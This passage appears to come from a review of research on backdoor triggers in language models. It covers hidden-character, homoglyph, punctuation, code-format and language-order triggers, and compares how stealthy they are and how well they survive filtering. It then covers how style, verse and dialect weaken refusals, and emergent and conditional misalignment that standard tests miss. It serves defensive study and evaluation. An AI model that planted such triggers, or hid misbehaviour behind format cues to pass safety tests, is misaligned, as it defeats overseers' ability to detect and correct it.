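The exact split depends on the tokeniser. Many older ones replaced any word containing an unrecognised character with a single "unknown word" token. Either way, the model receives a sequence that hardly ever occurs in ordinary English, so it is easy to learn as a trigger.

### Early attacks with hidden characters

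In *BadNL*, Chen, Salem and colleagues (2020) inserted zero-width and invisible control characters into one word of a review. With the trigger in the last word, the attack succeeded at least 99.3% of the time on three sets of reviews, and accuracy on clean text hardly fell. The researchers had added a poisoned copy of every training text, so half of the data was poisoned. On one set of film reviews, however, adding poisoned copies of 3% of the texts was enough for a 98.9% success rate.

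Li and colleagues used homoglyphs to attack a BERT model that detected toxic comments. They replaced the first few letters of some toxic training comments with look-alikes and labelled those comments harmless. At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack succeeded 83.7% of the time with one letter replaced and 98.7% with three. With three letters replaced, poisoning 87 comments, or 0.3% of the training set, still succeeded 97.9% of the time. The detector remained as good as before at classifying ordinary comments.

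Both teams attributed their success to the "unknown word" token, which the model had learned to link with the attacker's label. An emoji or a foreign name that the tokeniser doesn't recognise might therefore also trigger the backdoor. Li and colleagues expected their attack to work on social media, where such characters are common, so accidental activation could be a bigger problem there than in their tests. They acknowledged that a spell-checker could easily filter out the altered words. Many newer tokenisers have no "unknown word" token and split unfamiliar characters into smaller units instead, so these success rates may not apply to current models.

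### What Unicode normalisation repairs

Some characters have more than one valid encoding. For example, an "é" can be a single code point, or an "e" followed by a separate code point for the accent. Normalisation converts a text to one consistent encoding. The Unicode Consortium's *Normalization* describes four standard forms. NFC combines letters and accents where it can, and NFD splits them apart. NFKC and NFKD also replace typographic variants, such as circled letters, with plain characters.

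| Original text | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| "e" plus a separate accent | é as one code point | é as one code point |
| "fi" as a single joined character | Unchanged | f, i |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 |
| "pen" with a Cyrillic "е" | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| "pen" with a zero-width space | Unchanged | Unchanged |

None of the normalisation forms changes the Cyrillic "е", because they only merge versions of what Unicode treats as the same character. The Latin and Cyrillic letters look alike but belong to different alphabets.

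NFKC can also change the meaning of a text, for example by turning 2⁵ into 25. The Unicode Consortium therefore recommends NFC for general text and NFKC for identifiers such as usernames. In *Data interference*, Di Cristofaro (2025) nevertheless used NFKC on a collection of Instagram posts so that words in decorative lettering would count as ordinary words, and suggested also storing the original characters.

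A separate table of confusable characters, in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025), does cover the Cyrillic "е". It lists 6,565 characters, according to paultendo's *A threat model for Unicode identifier spoofing*. Software uses the table to reduce two strings to "skeletons" and compare them, so that a website can reject a new username that looks like an existing one. The table also maps 1 to l, 0 to O and m to rn, so "10 am" becomes "lO arn". The documentation for one such tool on MetaCPAN, a library of Perl software, warns against displaying, storing or sending skeletons, and they would make poor input for a language model too.

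Replacing only the Cyrillic look-alikes with Latin letters would damage Russian text. For example, "нет", the Russian for "no", would end up with a Latin "e" between two Cyrillic letters. A less damaging check flags words that mix alphabets. It catches the altered "pen" and leaves most Russian text alone, but it misses English words such as "pace", whose letters all have Cyrillic look-alikes. A filter can't simply ban the Cyrillic version, "расе", because it is also a form of the Russian word for "race".

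Deleting all zero-width characters causes similar damage. One Persian word means "a letter" with a zero-width character in it and "names" without it. The name "Sri Lanka" needs one to display correctly in Sinhala, and many emoji are simpler emoji joined by zero-width characters. The Unicode Consortium's rules for identifiers allow these characters only where a script needs them. A developer could adapt those rules to keep a Persian message intact while removing a zero-width space from an English word.

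### Combinations of punctuation marks

Ordinary punctuation marks are legitimate characters, so Unicode normalisation leaves nearly all of them alone. *Punctuation Matters! Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Language Models* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced PuncAttack, which uses combinations of two to four marks as triggers because the combinations are rarer than the individual marks. In news stories, for example, the trigger was an exclamation mark at one point and a question mark at the next. PuncAttack replaced existing punctuation and used BERT to find where the new marks would look most natural.

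At a poisoning rate of 10%, the attack succeeded more than 99.5% of the time against BERT and the similar model RoBERTa on news stories, online comments and film reviews. An older type of network learned the triggers less well in the longer texts, with success rates of 96.4% on comments and 95.0% on film reviews.

Sheng and colleagues also repeated the human-or-machine test from *Hidden Killer* with 200 news texts, 40 of which contained the trigger. The judges were right 78.3% of the time, which the researchers took as evidence that the trigger was hard to notice. But a judge who always answered "human" would have been right 80% of the time. The macro F1 score is a better measure because it gives equal weight to altered and unaltered texts. The judges scored 61.9, compared with 44.4 for always answering "human", so they noticed some of the altered texts. They scored 74.0 when the trigger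 was an unusual sentence structure, which suggests that punctuation is harder to spot.

PuncAttack also worked on a model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. Sheng and colleagues poisoned 400 passages, about 2% of the training set, by placing a question mark before one sentence and an exclamation mark after it. The model then took its answer from the marked sentence 95.1% of the time. Sheng and colleagues do not report how often an unpoisoned model would pick that sentence by chance.

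Software can safely remove some punctuation differences, for example by making all apostrophes straight. Replacing every question mark with a full stop would also destroy many triggers, but it would turn "You've finished?" into a statement.

### Capitals, spacing and lists

A model also receives layout as characters. In Markdown, a notation that many chat models use for formatting, a hash sign at the start of a line makes a heading and a hyphen makes a bullet point. Line breaks and extra spaces also affect the tokens.

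Removing these features damages some texts more than others. Collapsing double spaces does no harm in an email, but it can break Python code, where the spaces at the start of a line determine which commands belong together. Converting everything to lower case turns "US" into "us". The version of BERT that Sheng and colleagues attacked does this to all its input, so it couldn't learn a trigger that consisted only of capitals. Removing bullet points is easy, but a request written as a series of steps keeps that structure without them.

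Few experiments have tested these features separately as planted triggers. Tran and colleagues' study of code formatters is the clearest evidence that spacing and line breaks can work as triggers. Attacks that use only Markdown headings or bullet points are hard to find in published research.

### Comments and rearranged code

A preprint posted in July 2026 compared two kinds of trigger in computer code. Three triggers were fixed comments, which are notes for human readers that have no effect on a program. The other five were changes to the code itself that did not alter what it did, such as renaming a variable, writing a number as a sum or adding a line that never runs. The experiments used 61 versions of one small model, CodeGen (350 million weights), trained with low-rank adapters. The payload was a harmful line of code. The table shows average results at a poisoning rate of 5%.

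| Measure | Comments | Changes to the code |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, one trigger per model | 91.7% | 52.1% |
| Attack success rate, several triggers in one model | 90.7% | 31.0% |
| False activation rate, several triggers in one model | 2.0% | 17.5% |

The preprint's explanation is that the model linked each comment to its own payload but learned the code changes as one broad category of unusual-looking code. Four of the five models trained on a single code change also produced the payload 35% to 55% of the time when given a different change.

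This may overstate how well the models recognised unusual code. The preprint gives no false activation rates for the models trained on a single change. The model trained on numbers written as sums reacted to each of the five changes 45% to 49% of the time, so it might have reacted to ordinary code almost as often.

The fifth model, trained on renamed functions, hardly reacted to the other changes, and the preprint treats it as an exception. But in that test it reacted to its own trigger only 5% of the time, compared with 55.5% in another test at the same poisoning rate. A fault in the test may therefore explain the low figures.

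Larger models may learn layout more precisely. The 32-billion-parameter model of Tran and colleagues did, but only after extra training to tell formats apart. The July preprint tested only one programming language and one model size, so we can't tell from it whether larger models show the same difference between comments and code changes.

### The order of languages

In *CL-Attack*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the order of languages in a text as the trigger. They divided each text into three parts and translated them so that the first was in Chinese, the second in English and the third in German. The attack needs no unusual characters or wording, and people do mix languages in prompts, for instance by asking in English about a German document.

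The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 examples, 5% of them poisoned. The attack succeeded every time on film reviews and product reviews. On a question-answering task, it succeeded 91% to 100% of the time, compared with 31% to 56% when biblical style was the trigger.

The models had learned the exact sequence of languages. When Zheng and colleagues replaced one of the languages, removed one or swapped two, the success rate fell to zero. It stayed at 100% when they used different translation software, so the models had not simply learned to recognise one program's wording, as some of the early text classifiers may have done. The drop to zero is surprising, because each clean training text was in a single language and nothing in the data taught the models to ignore other mixtures.

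Translating every mixed-language message into one language removes this trigger, but Zheng and colleagues found that the attack still succeeded about a third of the time. They had also translated the poisoned training examples, which kept the attacker's labels. The clean examples were already in one language and were not translated, so the models could learn machine-translated wording as a new trigger. Translation can also make a request useless, such as when a user asks in English whether a German sentence is a good translation of a Chinese one.

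### Visibility, copying and accidents

An attacker has to choose between a trigger that readers overlook and one that survives ordinary handling, such as copying. In the experiments, the test texts went directly to the models, so the copying column in the table below is based on how software usually treats text.

| Trigger | Can a reader see it? | Does it survive copying and reformatting? | How likely is accidental activation? |
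|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width characters | No | Usually survives copying, but not retyping or filtering | Low in plain English, higher with Persian text or emoji |
| Look-alike letters | Rarely | Survives copying, but not retyping or spelling correction | Low, unless the model reacts to any unknown word |
| Punctuation combinations | Yes, but easy to overlook | Survives copying, but an editor may correct it | Depends on how common the combination is |
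| Capitals, spacing and lists | Yes, but looks normal | Often changes between programs | High, because many people use them |
| Code format | Yes, but looks normal | Survives until someone runs a different formatter | Constant among programmers who use that format |
| Order of three languages | Yes, immediately | Survives both, but not translation | Low, though higher with only two languages |

Common features are also harder for a model to learn as triggers. Chen and colleagues tested this with verb tenses. A very rare tense, as in "will have been managing", worked almost perfectly on film reviews. When they used the present perfect ("has managed") instead, attack success and normal accuracy both fell by about 10% on a set where 44% of the reviews already contained that tense. On another set, where 5.3% did, attack success fell by 0.5%.

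The best choice also depends on who supplies the trigger. Someone who sends a support ticket can paste in an invisible character, but a filter on incoming messages could remove it. The same filter wouldn't affect a code format that victims supply themselves.

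## How style changes refusals in models nobody has poisoned

Chat models trained to refuse harmful requests do so more reliably in some styles than in others. Any test for a planted trigger therefore needs to subtract the result from an unpoisoned copy of the model, the baseline that Shen and colleagues used for text classifiers. For refusals, the amount to subtract ranges from almost nothing to more than 30 percentage points, depending on the style and the model.

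### Asking for the answer in a style

Most of the 36 models that Xiao and colleagues tested complied more often when a harmful request kept its stylistic wording. The increase was largest in the Mistral family and smallest in the Gemma and Llama families, where compliance sometimes fell. The change did not correlate significantly with a model's size or release date.

However, removing that wording often left only a fragment. In a harmless example, "Create a list of healthy snacks" would become "healthy snacks", and a model might reply with a definition or ask what the user wants. Some of the increase could therefore come from making the request complete. In a smaller experiment, Xiao and colleagues took 50 harmful subjects and added an instruction to answer in one of six styles. The table shows how much this raised compliance, averaged over the same 36 models.

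| Requested style | Increase in compliance (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Shakespearean English | 28.7 |
| News story | 13.4 |
| Poem | 10.2 |
| Legal document | 5.1 |
| Program code | 3.5 |
| List | 1.5 |

Asking for a list also makes the request complete, but it raised compliance by only 1.5 points, so completeness can't explain the much larger increases for other styles. The effects also varied between models, which the averages don't show. Shakespearean English raised compliance in 31 of the 36 models, but the legal style did so in only 16.

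In this experiment, the harmful subject was always stated in plain words, and only the requested form of the answer changed. In most of the planted attacks described so far, the user's own message is written in the trigger style. These figures are therefore a baseline for triggers such as "answer as a poem", but only a rough guide to how a model treats a message written in verse.

Xiao and colleagues looked for an explanation in attention, the weights that a model gives to earlier tokens when it generates the next one. Models that gave more attention weight to the stylistic wording than to the harmful subject tended to show larger increases. The correlation was moderate (0.46) and did not hold on two of the seven test sets. Researchers also disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's behaviour.

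Rewording can also make a model refuse more often. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of refusals, six of eight models were 2 to 13 points less likely to comply when a harmful request was phrased as a question. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used the same test on much newer models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied with 17.0% of the original requests and with 13.4% on average across 20 rewordings, but with 26.1% of the requests in slang. A tester who looked only at the average would conclude that rewording made the model safer, and would miss that slang made it comply more often. *Mood Matters* (2026) is part of a wider literature on how rephrasing a harmful request can weaken refusals.

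### When harmless training data share a style

Xiao and colleagues also tested whether ordinary fine-tuning makes such weaknesses worse. If fine-tuning gives a model a weakness that appears only in one style, that style is an accidental trigger.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 harmless instructions, after removing examples whose answers dealt with safety. Some versions of the data contained only requests for lists, others contained only requests for poems, and one kept the original mixture of styles. Every version made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, especially when they asked for the same style as the training data. Training on the mixture weakened safety the least overall, and adding instructions with no stylistic wording removed much of the added effect of matching styles.

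After training on instructions that began "Create a list to", the model also complied more often with harmful requests that asked for a list in different words. Training on instructions that began with "Create" but did not ask for a list had a much smaller effect, even when the harmful requests also began with "Create".

With 10,000 training instructions, two styles weakened the same model's refusals in different ways. Training on requests for news stories raised compliance by 34 points when a harmful request asked for a news story, but by only 0.8 points when harmful requests kept their original wording, so the format had become close to a trigger. Training on requests for legal documents raised compliance by 57 points in the matching style and by 52 points in the original wording. The model had lost most of its refusals in any style, so a tester who tried only legal prompts would mistake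 a general loss of refusals for a trigger.

Xiao and colleagues propose a defence, SafeStyle, that adds 50 examples of refusals to the training data, with the requests reworded to ask for the same style as the rest. The table shows how much Llama-3.1-8B's compliance with harmful requests that ask for the training style changed after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

| Training style | No refusals added | Refusals in their original styles | Refusals in the training style (SafeStyle) |
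|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| News story | +34.2 | +4.5 | −8.2 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Program code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |

For lists, refusals in their original styles lowered compliance almost as much as refusals in the matching style did. Compliance for poems returned to its starting level only with refusals of requests that also asked for poems. Compliance fell by 34 points for Shakespearean English, so the original model must have already complied with at least 34% of such requests.

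SafeStyle gave the lowest compliance in 17 of 18 combinations of style and model, and in most of them the model still learned the new style nearly as well. Another defence, which limits how far training can change the first few words of an answer, was almost as safe for poems. With it, compliance rose by at most 0.6 points on any of the three models, but they learned to write poems less well. SafeStyle is meant for developers who adapt a model in good faith and can see which styles dominate their data, but a developer with poisoned data doesn't know which style the refusals should match.

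In the AAE poisoning study, Abbas and colleagues trained models on a mixture of poison and ordinary examples from the Dolly collection, and the models stopped refusing. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned three models on Dolly's instructions, with answers from GPT-4o and no poison, and compliance with harmful requests rose by 30 to 42 points. Their models and answers differed from those in the AAE study, but the result makes it more likely that the ordinary examples caused some of the lost refusals there.

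### Verse and vocabulary

The largest gap in unsafe answers between prose and restyled requests comes from a study of poetry. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn 1,197 harmful requests from a standard safety test into verse. They gave both versions to another model, Qwen3-14B, an open model that nobody had tampered with. It gave unsafe answers to 10.44% of the prose requests and 46.92% of the poems.

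A tester who found this gap in a downloaded model could easily suspect a planted poetry trigger. Even if a poisoned copy of Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 90% of the same poems, the poisoning would account for only 43 of those 90 percentage points, because the unpoisoned model already gives unsafe answers to 47% of them.

However, the poems differed from the prose in more than style. Sorokoletova and colleagues removed devices such as rhyme, metre and alliteration from the poems and added them to the prose, using 30 pairs of prompts for each test. On average, adding or removing a single device changed whether the answer was safe in about 16% of cases. When they added rhyme, 7 of 30 prose refusals became unsafe answers. The researchers attribute all seven changes to the synonyms they had substituted for explicit hazardous words to make the lines rhyme, rather than to the rhyme itself.

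They then tested vocabulary directly by putting the explicit terms back into the poems and removing them from the prose. These changes consistently affected whether the answers were safe, but substituting moderately neutral terms did not.

The effect therefore comes partly from word choice. If a model has been trained to refuse prompts containing certain words, a rewrite that removes those words can weaken the refusal, whatever its style. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that softened vocabulary and accumulated unusual features work together, and that no single poetic device is necessary. The gap of 36 points probably overstates the effect of poetic form alone. In the experiment with six requested styles, which kept the harmful words, asking for a poem raised compliance by 10 points. The comparison is loose because that experiment used different models and asked for poems in response,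 instead of writing the prompts as poems.

To measure the effect of a planted trigger, a tester needs to give the clean model exactly the same prompts as the poisoned one. An attacker's biblical or poetic rewrites may also soften the vocabulary, so different prompts in the same style could give the wrong baseline.

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined how the model processed the two versions. They recorded its attention to the prompt while it generated the first 50 tokens of each answer, and condensed the attention weights into 72 numbers, one for each combination of three stages of the answer, four groups of layers in the network, and six kinds of token in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful content or punctuation. They then trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict something from a model's internal measurements.

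| What the probe predicted | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whether the prompt was a poem or prose | 98.5% |
| Whether the answer to a prose prompt was unsafe | 67.3% |
| Whether the answer to a poem was unsafe | 65.8% |

Guessing would give roughly 50% in each case. More complex classifiers did no better at predicting safety. The researchers conclude that the model recognised poetry and processed it in a distinctive way, but that those attention patterns were of little use in predicting whether it would refuse.

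The high score for recognising poems is not very surprising, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose and the probe relied heavily on attention to punctuation. Sorokoletova and colleagues point out that, despite the low scores for safety, the model may have information about harm in parts of the network they did not measure.

They tested only one model, with its "thinking" mode switched off, so it answered without first writing out any reasoning. Switching it on might not have made the answers safer. When Latif and colleagues did so in four smaller Qwen3 models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though they did not use poems in that comparison.

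### Does dialect alone weaken refusals?

The experiments with planted AAE triggers did not show how much dialect changes refusals in an unpoisoned model. Two studies address this question, and most of the apparent disagreement between them disappears when each result is compared with that study's plain control. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) describes a "dialect jailbreak" that reduces refusals to nearly zero, while *What Drives Dialectal Jailbreaks?* (Xu, 2026) reports that plain translation into Chinese regional varieties had little effect.

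Haq and Saldías asked two models to respond in one sentence to unfinished Wikipedia sentences about politics, religion, race and gender from a public test set called BOLD. They wrote the instruction in standard English, AAE or Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. In other versions, the user stated an identity and gave the instruction in standard English. One model never refused. The table shows the results for the other, Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion weights, on 2,201 sentences per version.

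| Instruction | All refusals | Refusal rate | Explicit refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard English, no identity (control) | 100 | 4.5% | 5 |
| AAE | 119 | 5.4% | 3 |
| Singlish | 18 | 0.8% | 2 |
| Standard English, user is White | 455 | 20.7% | 15 |
| Standard English, user is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% | 6 |
| Standard English, user is Black | 637 | 28.9% | 7 |

AAE prompts drew slightly more refusals than the plain control, though the difference of 19 answers may be due to chance. AAE seems to reduce refusals only when compared with prompts that state an identity. The paper's statistical model obscures this by counting the plain control as one of the "implicit dialect" conditions. Its main estimate is that the odds of a refusal fall by about 98% from a stated White identity to the plain control, but neither of those prompts contains any dialect.

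Compared with the control, the identity versions also added the user's job and the words "I need help with this", so some of the gap between 4.5% and about 20% may be unrelated to identity. The comparison between identities is cleaner because only one word changed. In that comparison, Gemma refused users who said they were Black considerably more often than those who said they were White.

Singlish reduced refusals from 4.5% to 0.8%, but this is weak evidence about safety. About 98% of the refusals in the study were "soft", usually requests for the full prompt or more context. The study counts these as refusals because they delay the user, but they are a natural reply to half a sentence. The Singlish result also comes from a single instruction, which may have told the model more clearly what to do. Gemma explicitly refused five times with the control and twice with Singlish, which is too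 few to compare.

Haq and Saldías report that answers to dialect instructions were also slightly more negative about their subjects than answers to the control, by 0.006 for AAE and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. But completing a sentence from Wikipedia is rarely harmful, and Haq and Saldías leave open whether dialect would affect responses to malicious requests.

Xu tested 50 malicious requests on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner. In the control conditions, a language model translated each request and the target model received it once. The table shows how often the target model complied. Xu ran the English and Mandarin versions three times, so those rows give a range where the results differed.

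| Version of the request | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0–2% | 2% |
| Mandarin | 2–6% | 2% |
| Shanghainese | 2% | 4% |
| Cantonese | 2% | 0% |
| Classical Chinese | 2% | 8% |

The highest compliance rate was 8%, or four answers out of 50, for classical Chinese, a historical written language that nobody now uses in everyday speech. Compliance never exceeded 4% for the two living varieties. The three Mandarin runs on GPT-4o gave 2%, 6% and 2%, so rates can differ by a few points without any change of style.

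The sample is too small to rule out a modest effect, since 4% of 50 requests is compatible with a true rate of about 13%. Xu also notes that answers in Shanghainese and Cantonese were translated twice before scoring, which may have made some look less harmful. This study is still the better test of whether dialect weakens safeguards, because its requests were entirely in the regional variety and the right response was to refuse them. Neither study tested separate safety filters, whose error rates can also differ by dialect.

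There is less evidence on English dialects, but it does not point to weaker refusals either. Rana's study, described earlier, found nearly identical scores for AAE and standard English before any harmful training. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models to judge people's character from their tweets. Llama-3.1-8B refused for 42% of AAE tweets and 39% of standard English ones, usually with an objection to profiling people. Two other models almost never refused. The dialect was in the tweets being judged, so the result shows little about how models treat a user who writes in AAE.

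GPT-5.5 complied more often with harmful requests written in slang, and the African American English (AAE) that language models write for dialect experiments often contains slang. A study could therefore report a dialect effect that would disappear if its AAE prompts avoided slang.

Larger tests have been run in Arabic, since most speakers use a regional variety in everyday life and standard Arabic in formal writing. *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier models with harmful prompts in Arabic dialects. The models produced unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, though human checks suggested that the true rates were somewhat higher. For *SalamahBench*, Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues (2026) wrote 8,270 harmful prompts in standard Arabic and five regional varieties, from Moroccan to Saudi, and tested models built mainly for Arabic.

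The effect of dialect depended strongly on the model. The safest models in standard Arabic were mostly still the safest in the regional varieties, but a model's score in standard Arabic did not predict whether dialect would make it more or less safe, or by how much. Dialect also made answers worse for particular kinds of harm, which the overall scores did not show. A tester who suspects a planted dialect trigger therefore needs a baseline from the clean model in that dialect and on the same kind of harm.

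## Formats that become triggers by accident

A format can become a trigger without an attacker if the bad examples in a training set share it and the good examples don't. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on ordinary conversations and a batch of coding tasks whose code happens to be full of security flaws. As with the poisoned classifiers, the model fits all the data best by behaving badly only on prompts that look like the bad examples, so it learns to treat their format as a cue to misbehave.

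### Emergent misalignment

A model can learn much more from such a batch than how to write bad code. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the assistant didn't mention. The model then gave harmful answers to some questions unrelated to programming, such as praising Nazis, giving dangerous advice or writing that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. The training set contained only insecure code and no such opinions (Quanta Magazine, 2025). In his talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) reports essentially no misalignment from two controls, one using secure code and the other using insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason. The misaligned model also still refused most harmful requests, so it had not simply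 lost its safeguards.

The effect was stronger when a question looked like the training data. When the researchers put the same unrelated questions into prompts laid out like the coding tasks, every model they tested gave misaligned answers more often. For GPT-4o, the share of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65%, according to Dubiński and colleagues. In another experiment, the training data were number sequences from a model instructed to be evil. The model trained on them gave misaligned answers to prompts whose formatting resembled those sequences, for example when it had to reply with a series of words.

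The team also trained a model to write insecure code only when a deliberately chosen trigger was present. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions only when the trigger was present.

Evans suggests why the effect is both general and tied to the format. A malicious assistant is more likely to write insecure code than a well-meaning one, so each training step makes the model slightly more malicious. The model could fit the data by becoming malicious only on coding prompts, but when every example is bad, nothing in the data trains it to behave well elsewhere. If this is right, adding good examples should restore good behaviour on ordinary questions but leave the bad behaviour on prompts that look like code.

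### Remedies that pass the standard test

Dubiński and colleagues found this pattern with three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing in benign data, training on benign data afterwards, and adding prompts that present the bad behaviour as acceptable. They call the result conditional misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training context. They asked eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, and used GPT-4o to judge the answers. The table gives one or two results for each remedy.

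| Remedy | Bad training data | Model | Cue added to the test | Kind of cue | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing in 80% benign data | Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Fill in a template as a Python string | Mostly format | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Mixing in 80% benign data | Poisonous fish recipes | GPT-4o | Mention of fish or the sea | Content | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
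| 10,000 benign examples afterwards | Insecure code | GPT-4o | Fill in a template as a Python string | Mostly format | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| Requests that give a teaching purpose | Insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Classroom setting and a template | Both | Near 0% | 7.1% |
| A system prompt that asks for wrong answers | Wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | The same system prompt | Content | Near 0% | 21.6% |

Mixing in even a little benign data hid the problem. With 90% insecure code and 10% helpful conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of plain questions and 25.0% of questions with the Python-string instruction. Some misalignment remained under that instruction with only 5% insecure code. Average misalignment rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell.

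The Python-string instruction mentions code and also imposes a format, so it doesn't separate the effect of content from that of format. Other prompts help separate them. Questions embedded in a web application's code or in a fill-in-the-blank Python template tended to produce the most misalignment. A note that the user was a professional Python programmer, which changed only the content, produced a more moderate increase. Both cues therefore increased misalignment, and format seems to have had the stronger effect.

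In the recipe experiment, the good and bad examples had the same format. Recipes for fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and other recipes were safe, so only the subject distinguished them. The model reacted to the subject, giving misaligned answers to 8.7% of messages from a bored user on a fishing trip and to none from a user who was just bored. A model apparently learns whichever feature distinguishes the bad examples, so a format becomes a trigger only if it happens to distinguish them in the training data. However, GPT-4.1 also gave some misaligned answers to ordinary questions after the same kind of training.

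Benign training afterwards left very little misalignment, although the table labels the result "misaligned". The 0.41% rate is about ten answers out of 2,400 from three training runs, concentrated in two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The remedy may work less well in realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite work by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic on models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed these models' misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests of agent tasks.

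### Prompts that excuse the bad behaviour

The teaching-purpose data came from the original study, where they served as a control and caused no misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found that the data had appeared harmless only because the test questions were plain. When the questions were put in a classroom setting, GPT-4.1 trained on these data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o and nearly zero for models trained on secure code. The classroom prompt also contained a placeholder in capitals like those in code templates, so content and format could both have contributed. A code template that didn't mention a classroom clearly raised GPT-4.1's misalignment on a question about gender roles, which suggests that format alone had some effect.

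Inoculation prompting takes this idea further. The developer adds the same system prompt to every bad training example, instructing the model to behave badly, and removes the prompt after training. The model should then associate the behaviour with the prompt and behave well without it. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, GPT-4.1 learned insecure code under a prompt that called it malicious and evil. The trained model behaved well with no system prompt, but gave misaligned answers up to 31% of the time under several other prompts. Some of these were benign, such as instructions to be honest or to seek the truth. They had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on models trained on secure code.

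These cues are hard to classify as format or content, because prompts with a similar form but the opposite meaning sometimes had the same effect. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result for a special marker word placed in the training prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the marker with English synonyms often still produced misaligned behaviour, though the strength varied widely between training runs. The model had learned to react more to the marker itself than to the meaning of the sentence around it.

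Benign cues rarely trigger misalignment in some models and datasets. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) repeated one of the experiments on Qwen3-32B, with wrong trivia answers as the bad data, and found only 3 misaligned answers among 721 under a benign cue. Dubiński and colleagues had also found a low rate for that model and dataset.

The source of the training answers also matters. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own wrong answers instead of another model's, its misalignment fell from 21.6% to 11.6% under the exact training prompt and disappeared under the other prompts. With insecure code for teaching, the same change reduced misalignment under the classroom cue from 8.0% to zero. But it is not a reliable fix, because Qwen3-32B stayed at about 12% in the trivia experiment whichever model had written the answers.

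### Learning a boundary without good examples

A model may learn to confine its bad behaviour to a format even without benign examples in its training data. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained three models on bad medical advice alone. Every training request ended with an instruction to put the answer between start and end tags. When unrelated questions included this instruction, Qwen 2.5 gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of them, Llama 3.1 to 13.0% and Gemma 3 to 12.2%. Without the instruction, the rates were 0.0% to 1.0%. Adding benign medical advice without the tags to the training data made little difference.

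This result fits poorly with Evans's explanation, which predicts that misalignment should spread when the data contains nothing to counteract it. The two may be compatible if an instruction present in every example is so easy to learn from that the model needs to change little else. Evans's prediction fits the results on other subjects better. After training on risky financial advice, again with no benign data, the three models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without the instruction and 21% to 40% with it.

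Rewording the instruction roughly halved the rate in one Qwen model, from 21.8% to between 10% and 11%. Saxena concludes that the model had learned the instruction's meaning rather than its exact form. But both rewordings still named the start and end tags, so the model could have reacted to those words. A second test has the same problem. Its training instruction was to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". Variants in which the duck quacked or walked worked about as well, but all contained "duck".

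### The same content in another format

Most of these experiments changed the format of the test. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed the format of the training data and kept the content. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming exercises. For example, a question about donating blood became a request for a function, and the bad advice became the function's output. They did the same with a set of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, because training on that set also causes emergent misalignment. They also turned the insecure code into conversations in which a programmer asks for advice and gets a careless answer.

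All the models answered ordinary open questions. Training data in code format caused less misalignment than the same material written as advice, by an average of 52.5%. This is presumably a relative figure, meaning that the rate roughly halved, because one model gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time after training on the original medical advice.

The result fits the idea that misbehaviour is strongest when prompts resemble the training format, since the test questions look more like requests for advice than programming exercises. To show that the code format had become a trigger, the researchers would still need to put the test questions into code format too and see whether the misalignment came back. The rewriting also shortened some answers and changed their wording, so format was not the only difference.

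### What an average hides

A safety test that consists mostly of plain questions can miss conditional misalignment almost completely. Take an invented model that gives harmful answers to 0% of plain questions and 20% of questions in a code template. The test has 1,000 questions, of which 10, or 1%, use the template. The expected number of harmful answers is

990 × 0 + 10 × 0.2 = 2

The reported failure rate is 0.2%, which a developer might well accept. The test also has an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of finding no failures. If a company then builds the model into a programming tool that puts 60% of requests into the template, the tool's users get harmful answers 12% of the time, 60 times the reported rate.

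The average also exaggerates how well a remedy worked. Suppose that before the remedy the model failed on 20% of plain questions and 65% of templated ones, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code alone. The same test would have given an average failure rate of about 20.5%, so the remedy would appear to have removed 99% of failures, although it removed only 69% of those on templated questions.

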